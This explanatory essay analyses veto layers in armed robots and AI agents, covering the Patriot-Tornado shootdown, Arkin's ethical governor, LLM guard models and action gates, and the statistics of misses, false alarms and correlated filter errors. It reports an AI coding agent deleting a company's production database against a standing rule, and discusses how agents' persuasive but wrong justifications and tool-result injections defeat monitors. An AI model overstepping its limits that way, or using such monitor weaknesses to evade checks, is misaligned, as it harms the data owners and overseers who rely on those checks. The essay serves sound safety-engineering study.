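# How classification errors limit the safety of veto layers in weapons and language models

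## Veto layers and the classifications they read

A veto layer is a component that can block actions proposed by another component but does not propose any of its own. Engineers have designed veto layers for armed robots, where they can block the firing of a weapon, and for language models, where they can block an answer to a user or a command that a software agent is about to run. Part of the appeal is that a veto layer can apply a short rule that people can read and check, even if the component that proposes actions is large and hard to inspect.

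The veto layer applies its rule to a description of the situation, such as "this target is a combatant", "this request is harmless" or "this deletion has the owner's consent". The upstream classifier supplies that description, and it can be a vision model, a language model, a database entry or a person. If the classifier gets the situation wrong, the veto layer can apply its rule correctly and still let a prohibited action through.

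### A missile battery and a deleted database

On 22 March 2003, a US Army Patriot battery, a ground-based air-defence missile unit, detected a Royal Air Force Tornado on radar as the aircraft returned to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters) coming directly towards them. The crew sent an identification-friend-or-foe query, an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire on one in self-defence. The crew fired, killing both airmen.

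US and British investigators agreed that the battery had followed its rules. US Central Command's inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew fired "in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement" (quoted in American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). Caplin (2004), then a junior defence minister, told the British Parliament that the battery had misidentified the aircraft while following its self-defence rules.

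The mistake was in the classification. The Patriot computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the RAF's Board of Inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure, that the aircrew didn't know about. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The lesson, according to an analysis on The Cove, an Australian Army website, is that automatic systems "will work within the parameters given to them".

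The Board also criticised the rules of engagement as not robust enough to prevent a friendly aircraft from being classified and engaged as a missile. It thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the flight path was about to change. So the crew applied their rule correctly, but a rule that required more evidence might have saved the aircraft.

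The software case dates from spring 2026. PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, was using an AI agent in the code editor Cursor for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to resolve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production database. The agent later wrote to the chief executive that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging.

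Railway's system did check the request. Nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but the request carried a valid access token that the agent had found on the user's machine. The request "was authenticated, and our API honored it", Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The API (application programming interface), the channel through which programs send a service commands, would have accepted a command from a person or a deployment script in the same way.

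Nothing in that request was strictly false. The token was genuine and gave access to the whole account, but the check wrongly treated it as evidence that the customer wanted this deletion. Railway's dashboard would have held the same deletion for 48 hours in case the user changed their mind. The API ran it immediately, though the company changed that within the week. Abdelwahab says that the customer has all its data back, while Chandler reports a recovery from a three-month-old backup that left PocketOS's customers with significant gaps.

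The agent also had a standing instruction never to run certain destructive commands unless the user asked for them. That instruction was not a veto layer, because the model that proposed the deletion also had to apply the instruction.

The Patriot battery and the agent both made ordinary errors, without an adversary deceiving them. Deliberate evasion of filters is a large, separate subject, but ordinary errors alone raise the more basic question of how much safety a correct rule can add when its input may be wrong.

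### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed a veto layer for armed robots and set out every step between the sensor and the weapon. This detail makes it unusually easy to study how classification errors limit the layer's safety. He called it the ethical governor, after the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the US Army Research Office funded the wider project with a three-year, $300,000 grant, but it was unclear whether the Defense Department would ever use the result. Arkin and two colleagues demonstrated a prototype in simulation in 2009.

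The governor sits between the robot's behavioural controller, which proposes actions, and the actuators that carry them out. For each relevant object, such as a possible target, the perceptual system must supply the governor with a pair $(p, \lambda)$, where $p$ is a perceptual class (for instance, combatant or noncombatant) and $\lambda$ is a measure of certainty. Each class also has a threshold $\tau$, specific to the mission and fixed before it begins. While $\lambda$ for a candidate target is below $\tau$, the robot may not engage it, though it can manoeuvre to get a better look.

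An evidential reasoning module then turns the perceptual data, the mission parameters and any outside intelligence into logical assertions, such as that the target is inside a designated kill zone or close to a medical facility. The module rebuilds all the assertions each time the controller proposes an action.

The governor compares these assertions with two sets of constraints. Prohibitions come from the laws of war, which sit in a long-term memory that nobody can alter without a special two-key permission, and from the rules of engagement for the particular mission. Obligations, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, come from the rules of engagement alone. For the robot to fire, every prohibition has to come out false and at least one obligation has to come out true. If $E$ is the set of assertions, the core of the rule is

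$$\text{permit} \iff \lambda \ge \tau \;\wedge\; \big(\text{no } c \in C_{\text{forbidden}} \text{ holds in } E\big) \;\wedge\; \big(\text{some } c \in C_{\text{obligate}} \text{ holds in } E\big).$$

The remaining condition is proportionality. A collateral-damage estimator searches the available weapons and release positions for a combination that will neutralise the target while doing no more damage than its military importance allows. If the search fails or any earlier condition is not met, a component called the lethality permitter replaces the lethal command with a nonlethal one. The robot continues its mission, and the governor reports to the planning system which constraint caused the refusal. A human operator can override the governor to permit or prevent firing. According to Communications of the ACM, an override that permits firing requires approval from two people and sends a message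 to military lawyers for review.

In one simulated run, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a cemetery that lies inside a kill zone. Both conditions of the relevant prohibition, "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", are true, so the governor suppresses the attack. In another run, the target is a convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. The governor finds a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, and permits the attack even though the people in the taxi may die.

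Both runs start from a correct identification. The soldiers are soldiers, and the evidence includes the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the demonstration tests whether the governor draws the right conclusion from true premises, which it does. But if the evidence module had produced no assertion about the cemetery, that prohibition would have evaluated to false and would not have blocked the attack.

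Arkin describes it as a "major assumption" of the research that robots can accurately discriminate targets, with measures of uncertainty attached, despite the fog of war. He believes that this will prove possible. The governor can act on such information only if another system produces it, and the simulations do not show that such a system exists. The threshold $\tau$ offers some protection against doubtful identifications, but $\lambda$ comes from the same perceptual system as $p$, so a wrong identification with a high $\lambda$ will still pass the threshold.

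Arkin gives his reasons for optimism in a later article, *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers and to combine information from more sources faster. He adds that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when identification is uncertain. But he calls the first steps "very preliminary" and lists better discrimination of targets, above all of combatants from noncombatants, among the "daunting problems remaining". Whether machines can discriminate between targets well enough is still in dispute.

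### Requests, outputs and tool calls

In a system built on a language model, a veto fits naturally at three points: the user's request, the model's output, and any tool call an agent uses to change something outside the conversation, such as by running a command or cancelling an order. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers who build agents with the company's software kit, describes a separate kind of check for each.

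A check on the request receives what the user has typed but not the answer, which may not exist yet, so it has to infer from the question alone how the answer might be used. It can stop the model before anything happens, but only if it runs first. According to OpenAI's documentation for the kit, the input check runs alongside the model by default to save time, and the agent may already have used its tools when the check triggers. Developers who prefer safety to speed can switch to a blocking mode. The check also runs only for the first agent in a chain, so it does not cover what that agent passes on to others.

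A check on the output receives the finished text. It can establish whether the answer contains the dangerous detail that the user seemed to be requesting, which no check on the request can do. It still has no access to the reader's intentions, and it cannot undo the agent's earlier actions. If the agent deletes a file and then writes a polite summary, the output check receives only the summary.

For requests and outputs, the classifier is usually a guard model, which labels text as allowed or disallowed. The veto layer simply blocks whatever is labeled disallowed, so its decisions depend almost entirely on the label. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which proposes an alternative for agents, describes guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as sorting text by fixed lists of harms and "treating safety as a property of text in isolation". This suits agents poorly, as *AgentTrust* (2026) illustrates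 with "rm -rf /", a command to erase everything on a computer's file system. Llama Guard's verdict on the command will depend on the surrounding text, although what matters is that the action is irreversible.

An action gate is a veto layer that checks each tool call of a software agent before it runs. Since it receives the command itself, it can take the irreversibility into account. Designs differ a good deal in what else they receive:

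- The gate in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) gets the agent's current plan, the proposed call and its arguments. It can pass the call, block it or send back corrective feedback, and if the agent runs out of retries it blocks the call for good and alerts a person.
- *MAS-Guard* (2026) intercepts user inputs, tool calls, tool results and the agent's responses. One of its checks assesses whether an action that changes something has support in the user's intent and the context of execution.
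- The gate for the coding agent Claude Code gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose and not the results that tools return.

The Claude Code gate deliberately withholds the agent's prose and tool results from its classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the prose may contain persuasive but wrong justifications ("this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier"), and that hostile instructions get in through tool results. Including both made the classifier do worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. But without them, if an agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it.

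A person can hold the veto instead. Claude Code asks its user for approval by default, and OpenAI's kit lets developers pause a run until someone approves the next step. The classification problem remains, because the person also has to judge what the action is and what it will affect. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, and over time some stop paying close attention to what they approve.

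### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A veto layer can go wrong in two ways.

| | The layer allows it | The layer blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| **The action is prohibited** | Miss | Correct block |
| **The action is permitted** | Correct pass | False alarm |

The miss rate is the share of prohibited actions that the layer lets through, or misses divided by the top row's total. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted actions that it blocks, or false alarms divided by the bottom row's total. Many sources call these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate.

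For a veto layer, in weapons or in software, a miss is a prohibited action that got through. A false alarm is a permitted action that was blocked, as when a governor holds fire on a lawful target or a chatbot refuses a harmless question. People in air defence use the words differently. When the Ministry of Defence writes that the Patriot crew's training had not focused on "identifying false alarms", it means harmless tracks that look like threats. To a radar operator, the Tornado was a false alarm. For a veto layer it was a miss, because firing on a friendly aircraft was a prohibited action that the rules failed to stop. The deletion of PocketOS's database was a miss for the same reason.

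The threshold is the score at which the layer changes its verdict. Raising it makes one type of error rarer and the other more common, and which is which depends on what the score measures. Arkin's $\lambda$ is the certainty that a target belongs to a given class, so a higher threshold $\tau$ for combatants makes the robot more reluctant to shoot, which leads to fewer misses and more false alarms. A guard model that scores text for harmfulness blocks text above a cut-off, so a higher cut-off leads to more misses and fewer false alarms.

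Anthropic's figures give a sense of how much a gate's miss rate can rise when its false-alarm rate is reduced. The gate has a fast first stage instructed to err on the side of blocking. Alone, this stage has a false-alarm rate of 8.5% on real traffic and a miss rate of 6.6% on a set of 52 real actions that overstepped what the user had authorised. Whatever it flags goes to a second stage, which gets the same input but reasons before deciding. With both stages, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.4% and the miss rate rises to 17%, or about nine of the 52. Adding a stage that reasons is more than a change of threshold, but the effect is similar, with fewer false alarms and more misses. The 17% is a rough figure because the sample of prohibited actions is small.

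The number of prohibited actions that get through depends on both the miss rate and the base rate, which is the share of proposed actions that are prohibited. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which ten are prohibited. A gate with a miss rate of 17% and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% will stop about eight of the ten and let about two through. It will also block about 40 permitted actions, so only about one block in six is justified. If 100 of the 10,000 actions are prohibited, the same gate will let about 17 through, and about two blocks in three will be justified.

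## Why a rule cannot correct the classification it reads

By improving the rule, an engineer might hope to stop the prohibited actions that a gate still lets through. But if the mistake is in the description, a rule that reads only the description can't stop them without also blocking permitted actions. The argument has three premises:

1. The rule's verdict depends only on the description it receives.
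2. Two cases with the same description therefore get the same verdict.
3. The upstream classifier sometimes gives a prohibited case the same description as a permitted one.

When the classifier gives a harmful case and a harmless one the same label, the rule either allows both, which is a miss, or blocks both, which is a false alarm. The veto layer inherits these errors from its classifier even if the rule itself is perfect.

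### How well the premises hold

If "description" means everything that reaches the rule, the verdict depends only on the description by definition. Arkin's governor receives a target's class, certainty and position, along with any outside intelligence. If the perceptual system mistakes an ambulance crew for combatants but the map correctly places them beside a hospital, the prohibition on attacking hospitals can still stop the attack. One wrong entry therefore does not always let a prohibited action through, and the argument applies only to errors that nothing else in the description exposes.

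Randomness doesn't help a rule separate permitted cases from prohibited ones that have the same description. A coin toss might give two such cases different verdicts, but the chance of a block would be the same for both, so the rule would stop the same share of permitted cases as of prohibited ones. Memory doesn't help by itself either. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a paper on monitoring autonomous agents, proves that if the whole sequence of observations has the same probability distribution in harmful and harmless runs, the monitor raises the alarm equally often in both, even if it stores the transcript and processes it further. To distinguish them, the monitor needs additional evidence that differs between the two kinds of run.

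Whether and how often classifiers confuse prohibited cases with permitted ones is an empirical question. Many classification errors do not change the rule's verdict. If a robot may attack both tanks and armoured trucks, a vision model that mistakes a tank for an armoured truck does not cause the rule to miss a prohibited attack. Errors matter when they confuse a prohibited target with a permitted one, as when the Patriot system classified a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile.

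### The least error that the evidence allows

Statisticians have an exact measure of how far a rule could separate prohibited from permitted actions. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of descriptions among prohibited actions and $P_0$ the distribution among permitted ones. For any set of descriptions, one can compare the share of prohibited actions that fall in the set with the share of permitted actions that do. The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1)$, is the largest gap that any set produces. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Every rule then obeys

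$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} \;\ge\; 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_1).$$

The proof is short. Let $B$ be the set of descriptions that the rule blocks. The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted actions in $B$, or $P_0(B)$. The miss rate is the share of prohibited actions outside $B$, or $1 - P_1(B)$. Adding them gives

$$\text{miss rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} = 1 - \big[P_1(B) - P_0(B)\big],$$

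and the gap in square brackets can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest gap there is. A rule that tosses coins is an average of rules that don't, so it can't beat the bound either. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, describe the inequality as well known and use it to study an attacker who tries to work out from published statistics whether a particular person's record is in a dataset.

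Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives a gate one of three descriptions of each action:

| Description | Share of prohibited actions | Share of permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 10% | 85% |
| Unclear | 20% | 10% |
| Unauthorised | 70% | 5% |

The descriptions "unclear" and "unauthorised" together cover 90% of prohibited actions and 15% of permitted ones. No other set of descriptions has a larger gap, so the total variation distance is 0.75 and the two error rates must add up to at least 25 percentage points. Blocking both descriptions achieves this minimum, with 10% misses and 15% false alarms. Blocking only "unauthorised" gives 30% misses and 5% false alarms. This raises the total to 35 points, but an operator who cares more about false alarms might still prefer it.

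The total variation distance only summarizes the ceiling. The full ceiling is the lowest achievable miss rate at each false-alarm rate, a curve that Dong and colleagues call the trade-off function. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) states the Neyman–Pearson lemma in terms of false alarms and missed detections. According to the lemma, a rule reaches this curve by comparing how likely each description is among prohibited actions and among permitted ones. It blocks the descriptions for which the ratio of these likelihoods is highest, and decides at random at the boundary if necessary.

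Processing the evidence can't improve the trade-off curve. If a programmer merges "unclear" into "authorised" before the description reaches the gate, the total variation distance falls from 0.75 to 0.65, and no later step can separate the two again. Merging "unclear" into "unauthorised" leaves the distance at 0.75 but removes the option with 5% false alarms. Both are examples of the data-processing inequality, which Dong and colleagues prove for the whole curve. A rule on processed evidence is equivalent to a rule on the original evidence that does the processing first, so the best rule on the original evidence must be at least as good.

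The inequality applies to every stage between the scene and the verdict. A camera, a vision model and a rule can each lose information that separates prohibited from permitted actions, but none of them can add information missing from its input. The same is true of a model that reasons at length. The second stage of Anthropic's gate gets the same input as the first, so its reasoning can only bring the gate closer to the ceiling set by that input.

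Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, measured how close language models come to it. The models monitored a service with several customers. They read one request and its answer, then decided whether the answer contained the customer's own data or someone else's. Xu constructed the data to set the total variation distance. In one version, the leaked value and the customer's own value came from the same pool and a coin toss decided which was which, so the distance was exactly 0. At the other extreme, the leaked value was always of the wrong type, such as a blood group where a delivery address should have been, and the distance was 1.

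Xu scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, which is 100% minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, so guessing scores 50%. With a distance of 0, all nine models scored about 50%, which is the best any monitor can do at that distance. With a distance of 1, they averaged 60.9%, far short of what their evidence allowed. A 20-line program that checked whether the value belonged to the right field scored 100%, and telling the models to make this check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8% in a related comparison.

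Some of a classifier's errors may be avoidable. Irreducible error remains for every possible classifier because the available evidence looks the same in both classes. Xu divides the rest into error from missing knowledge, such as which values a field can hold, and error from poor use of the evidence and knowledge the monitor has. A downstream rule cannot identify which kind of error produced the description it reads. Engineers can reduce errors from missing knowledge or poor use by improving the classifier, but irreducible error falls only if they collect new evidence.

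Another of Xu's tests compared new evidence with more thought. Models scored 50.4% when they had to imagine the service's response if another customer's data had been different. They scored 90.0% when the service ran the request again with different data and they had an explicit rule for comparing the responses. The Patriot crew might have benefited from new evidence in the same way if they had waited for the Tornado's flight path to change.

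### What a rule can do with a yes/no label

Many veto layers receive the simplest possible description, a label that says either "prohibited" or "permitted". Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out everything a rule can do with such a label. Their subject was fairness in decisions such as lending, but the geometry is the same. The rule can follow the label, reverse it, or ignore it by always giving the same answer. Every other rule is a random mixture of these. With Anthropic's miss rate of 17% and false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the pure options are:

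| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the label | 17% | 0.4% |
| Reverse the label | 83% | 99.6% |
| Allow everything | 100% | 0% |
| Block everything | 0% | 100% |

Reversing the label makes sense only if it is worse than chance. The ceiling for this label is therefore two straight lines, one from "block everything" to "follow the label" and the other from there to "allow everything".

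A veto layer can have a lower miss rate than its classifier, and can even reach zero misses by blocking everything, but a rule that reads only the label can reduce misses only by also blocking more permitted actions. Suppose the rule blocks every action labeled "prohibited" and a random half of those labeled "permitted". Its miss rate falls from 17% to 8.5%, but its false-alarm rate rises from 0.4% to 50.2%. The "permitted" label doesn't distinguish permitted actions from mislabeled prohibited ones, so the rule blocks the same proportion of each.

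### A million proposed actions

The earlier example had 10,000 proposed actions, one in 1,000 of them prohibited. With 1,000,000 actions, the same invented base rate and Anthropic's error rates, the gate lets through 170 of the 1,000 prohibited actions and blocks 3,996 permitted ones. About 17% of its 4,826 blocks are right. (It is a coincidence that this is close to the miss rate.)

If $b$ is the base rate, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are right is

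$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}.$$

The base rate has a large effect on this share:

| Prohibited actions per million | Let through | Permitted actions blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 10 | About 2 | 4,000 | 0.2% |

The gate removes 83% of the prohibited actions in every row, but as prohibited actions become rarer, false alarms make up a growing share of its blocks. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* described this problem in systems that detect break-ins to computer networks. Under assumptions he considered reasonable, the false-alarm rate limited these systems' performance, and it might have to be unattainably low for most alarms to be real.

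A low share of correct blocks can also lead to misses later. The lecture slides *Intrusion Detection*, from the University of Texas, give an example in which 1% of traffic is hostile and a detector classifies both hostile and harmless traffic correctly 90% of the time. About 92% of its alarms are false. The slides warn that people may respond to frequent false alarms by ignoring the system or disabling it, and a disabled veto layer misses every case it should block.

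### Adding a second filter

One way to reduce the 170 misses is to add a second filter and block an action if either filter flags it. If the second filter also has a miss rate of 17% and its misses are independent of the first filter's, it lets through 17% of the 170, or about 29. If it misses exactly the same actions as the first, all 170 still get through. The second filter also adds false alarms, unless it flags only permitted actions that the first already blocks. If it has the same false alarm rate as the first and its errors are independent, the number of permitted actions blocked rises from 3,996 to about 7,980.

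Two filters can miss the same actions even if they have no fault in common, because some actions are harder to classify than others. Suppose that each filter misses 5% of easy prohibited actions and 65% of hard ones, and that a fifth of the prohibited actions are hard. The average miss rate is still 17%. Now let the two filters err independently on every individual action. Both miss 0.25% of the 800 easy actions and about 42% of the 200 hard ones, so about 87 get through, three times as many as the simple multiplication predicts. In general, if $m(x)$ is the miss rate on action $x$, the joint miss rate is

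$$\mathbb{E}\big[m(x)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[m(x)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}\big(m(x)\big),$$

and the variance is positive whenever difficulty varies. Engineers have known of the problem for decades from software reliability, where Eckhardt and Lee showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make independently written programs fail together.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested whether action gates make independent errors. The test set had 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked, and no adversary adapted to the gates. The gates were a set of 174 text patterns and four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions, or 10.5%. If their errors had been independent, about 1.1% of the 560 would have got past both, but 29 did, or 5.2%. The text patterns missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but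 only seven actions, or 1.3%, got past both the patterns and one of these judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

Yang converts such results into an effective number of layers, the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate. If a reviewer's request for human review counts as a miss, any two judges had between 1.2 and 1.4 effective layers, while the text patterns plus one judge had between 1.9 and 2.1. Two filters that each miss 17% of prohibited actions would let through 29 of the 1,000 if they were independent, but roughly 80 to 115 if they had as many effective layers as Yang's pairs of judges.

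These results favour combining different kinds of filter, with some reservations. Yang didn't detect a correlation between the patterns and the judges, but a formal test didn't establish independence. All the actions came from the project that built the patterns, and the patterns missed 52.9% in a subset they weren't designed for, which was mostly about cloud services. Every filter missed most of the risky commands collected by another team, and on those commands the pairs of patterns and judges fell about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

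A filter's own miss rate is a poor guide to how much it adds to a stack. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the text patterns, the patterns' miss rate fell by a fifth, but stacks of three judges plus the patterns caught no more than before, because at least one judge in each stack had already caught each action that the new rules stopped.

Using judges from different companies may not help much. Yang found no clear advantage from doing so, and a judge from a third vendor shared misses with the others about as strongly as judges from one vendor did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more correlation between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Both findings could be right, because that paper measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both erred, while Yang measured how often two judges let through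 the same prohibited action.

More capable models may make the problem worse. *Correlated Errors* found that errors are more correlated among individually accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities rise. The second paper found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain its trend. In Yang's data, however, difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses among judges, depending on the measure.

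A majority vote among models does not correct mistakes that most of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The study used exam-style questions and did not test safety filters, but a vote among filters would also fail if most of them missed the same actions.

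### When the proposer uses the same label

A veto layer adds no protection if it only checks a label that the proposing component has already used to select its actions. Suppose a robot proposes to fire only at people its vision model labels "combatant", and the veto layer blocks fire at anyone without that label. Every proposed target already has the label, so the check passes them all. Even if the vision model mislabels only 1% of civilians, those are the only civilians the robot proposes to attack, and the check blocks none of those attacks.

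Arkin's simulations partly had this structure. The behavioural controller proposed attacking any enemy target the system had identified, and the governor's check on identification relied on the same perceptual system. The governor could still block an attack near a cemetery or hospital, because the controller had not used that information to choose its targets. But the check on identification could not have protected a civilian whom the perceptual system had confidently mistaken for a soldier.

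The same problem can arise in software when a gate accepts the agent's account of an action. If a gate had allowed deletions in staging but relied on PocketOS's agent to identify the volume's environment, it would have acted on the agent's wrong guess. This is another reason for Anthropic to withhold the agent's prose from its gate, since the prose can contain mistakes as well as excuses.

Developers who test a veto layer on a general collection of prohibited actions can underestimate its miss rate in use, because the proposer determines which prohibited actions reach the layer, and those may be the ones that look permitted. Anthropic avoids much of this problem by testing on 52 actions that the agent actually attempted.

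### Choosing between misses and false alarms

If some error is unavoidable, the designer has to decide which kind to accept. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard answer, which is to choose the verdict with the lowest expected cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an action is prohibited, given its description. Allowing it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and blocking it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, where $C_{\text{miss}}$ and $C_{\text{false}}$ are the costs of a miss and a false alarm. Blocking is cheaper when $p\,C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$, or

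$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule should block any action with more than a 1% chance of being prohibited.

In the example with a million actions, an action labelled "prohibited" has a 17% chance of being prohibited, and one labelled "permitted" has a chance of about one in 5,850. What the gate should do with these labels depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is less than about 4.8 times as bad, the gate should allow everything. If it is between 4.8 and about 5,850 times as bad, the gate should follow the label. Above that, the gate should block everything, because even an action labelled "permitted" is too likely to be prohibited.

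The harm an error does varies with the system and the action. Anthropic reports that a false alarm in Claude Code usually leads to a single retry, because the agent is told why it was blocked and finds another way. Deleting a company's only copy of its database could easily be more than 5,850 times as bad as that, while an unwanted change to a draft document wouldn't be. So a label good enough for one kind of action can be far too weak for another. Arkin argues that a robot can hold its fire because it doesn't need to protect itself, which amounts to arguing that false alarms do little harm. They would do more harm if soldiers nearby depended on the robot for protection.

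The formula sets a point on the trade-off curve without removing any errors, and that point is wrong if the estimate of $p$ is wrong. The estimate has to account for the base rate as well as the classifier's output. If prohibited actions were ten times rarer, an action labeled "prohibited" would have only about a 2% chance of being prohibited, and following the label would make sense only if a miss were at least about 48 times as harmful as a false alarm.

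Designers often make the choice more simply by setting a default. A default-deny layer blocks an action unless something shows that it is permitted, and a default-allow layer allows it unless something shows that it is prohibited. The difference matters when the description is missing or unclear:

| Action and description | Default-deny | Default-allow |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited, described as permitted | Miss | Miss |
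| Prohibited, no clear description | Correct block | Miss |
| Permitted, no clear description | False alarm | Correct pass |
| Permitted, described as prohibited | False alarm | False alarm |

Default-deny protects against a classifier that returns no answer, but not against one that returns a wrong answer with high confidence. It can also block many permitted actions. If the classifier in the example had no clear answer for 10% of prohibited actions and 10% of permitted ones, default-allow would let through 100 prohibited actions. Default-deny would stop all 100 but would also block 99,900 permitted actions.

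One system can use both defaults. Arkin's governor is default-deny about the target, whose identification must reach a certainty threshold before the system can attack. But it is default-allow about the surroundings, since a cemetery the system fails to notice won't stop an attack. The dangerous errors are therefore false positives about the target and false negatives about the surroundings.

Anthropic also combines default-deny with default-allow. Its gate treats anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the dangerous error is to mistake something the user said for permission. But file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, so the system allows them without checking whether the user wanted them.

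### Careful proposers and richer descriptions

A veto layer's misses do less total harm if the other component rarely proposes anything prohibited, but this is a better reason to build careful proposers than to rely on the veto. With ten prohibited actions in a million instead of 1,000, the same gate lets through about two instead of 170. That improvement comes from the proposer. The gate still blocks 83% of prohibited actions, and now only one block in about 480 is correct. Even the 83% may be too optimistic, because a careful proposer will already have discarded the obviously prohibited actions. Those that remain will tend to be the ones it misclassified as permitted, and a gate with similar evidence may well misclassify them too.

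A more serious objection is that a rule could read the classifier's score or the raw evidence instead of a bare label. Hardt and colleagues note that a continuous score can carry more information than a yes/no answer. Anthropic's two stages suggest how much this can matter. The first stage alone has a miss rate of 6.6% and a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. A rule that had only the final label from both stages, and that blocked "permitted" actions at random until its miss rate fell to 6.6%, would have a false-alarm rate of about 61%. The final label omits information in the input that would have allowed a much lower false-alarm rate.

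The inheritance argument is therefore strongest against a rule that reads only a label. A rule that reads the raw evidence can correct a classifier that used the evidence badly, as Xu's 20-line program did when it caught leaks that nine language models often missed. The total-variation bound still applies to such a rule, but it now depends on the distance for the raw evidence, which is at least as large as the distance for the label and may be much larger.

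A rule can work directly from the raw evidence when someone can write down what distinguishes a prohibited case in that evidence. A simple program can check whether a blood group appears in an address field, and people can list text patterns for many destructive commands, though Yang's patterns missed over half of the cases outside the area they were written for. Nobody knows how to write a short rule that determines from an image's pixels whether the person shown is a civilian. A rule that did so would itself have to be a classifier, with its own error rates, and would lose the simplicity that made the veto layer attractive.

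## Telling civilians from combatants

The laws of war allow attacks on combatants and military objectives but forbid attacks on civilians, soldiers who are out of the fight, and protected buildings. An armed robot's veto layer could apply this rule in a few lines of code if it were given each target's class. These classes come mainly from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states.

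| Class | May a force attack it? | What decides membership |
|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Yes | Belonging to a party's armed forces, other than as a medic or chaplain |
| Civilian | No | Not being a combatant |
| Civilian directly participating in hostilities | Yes, while participating | Conduct, and its connection to the fighting |
| Person out of combat | No | Capture, a clear intention to surrender, or incapacity through wounds or sickness, with no hostile act and no attempt to escape |
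| Protected object, such as a school or hospital | No, unless its use makes it a military objective (for a hospital, only after a warning) | Function |

The Protocol defines a civilian only as a person who is not a combatant, so a classifier has no positive feature to look for. A uniform is good evidence that someone is a combatant, but people in any of the first four rows may lack one, and any of them may have a rifle within reach. When the uniform isn't enough to decide, the classifier must infer what the person is doing or intends to do. For a building, it must infer what the building is for.

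### Shepherds, farmers and wounded soldiers

In parts of Somalia and Afghanistan, herders carry rifles against thieves and predators. A drone's camera may show one of these men with his rifle and goats. The law treats him as a civilian, since carrying a weapon is not in itself participation in hostilities. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set three conditions for direct participation in its *Interpretive Guidance* (2009). The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations, or to kill or injure people, or destroy things, that the law protects. The harm must follow directly from the act. And the act must support one side in the conflict against another. A herder who shoots at a thief does not meet the last condition. One who radios a patrol's position to the gunners about to shell it meets all three, even if he is unarmed.

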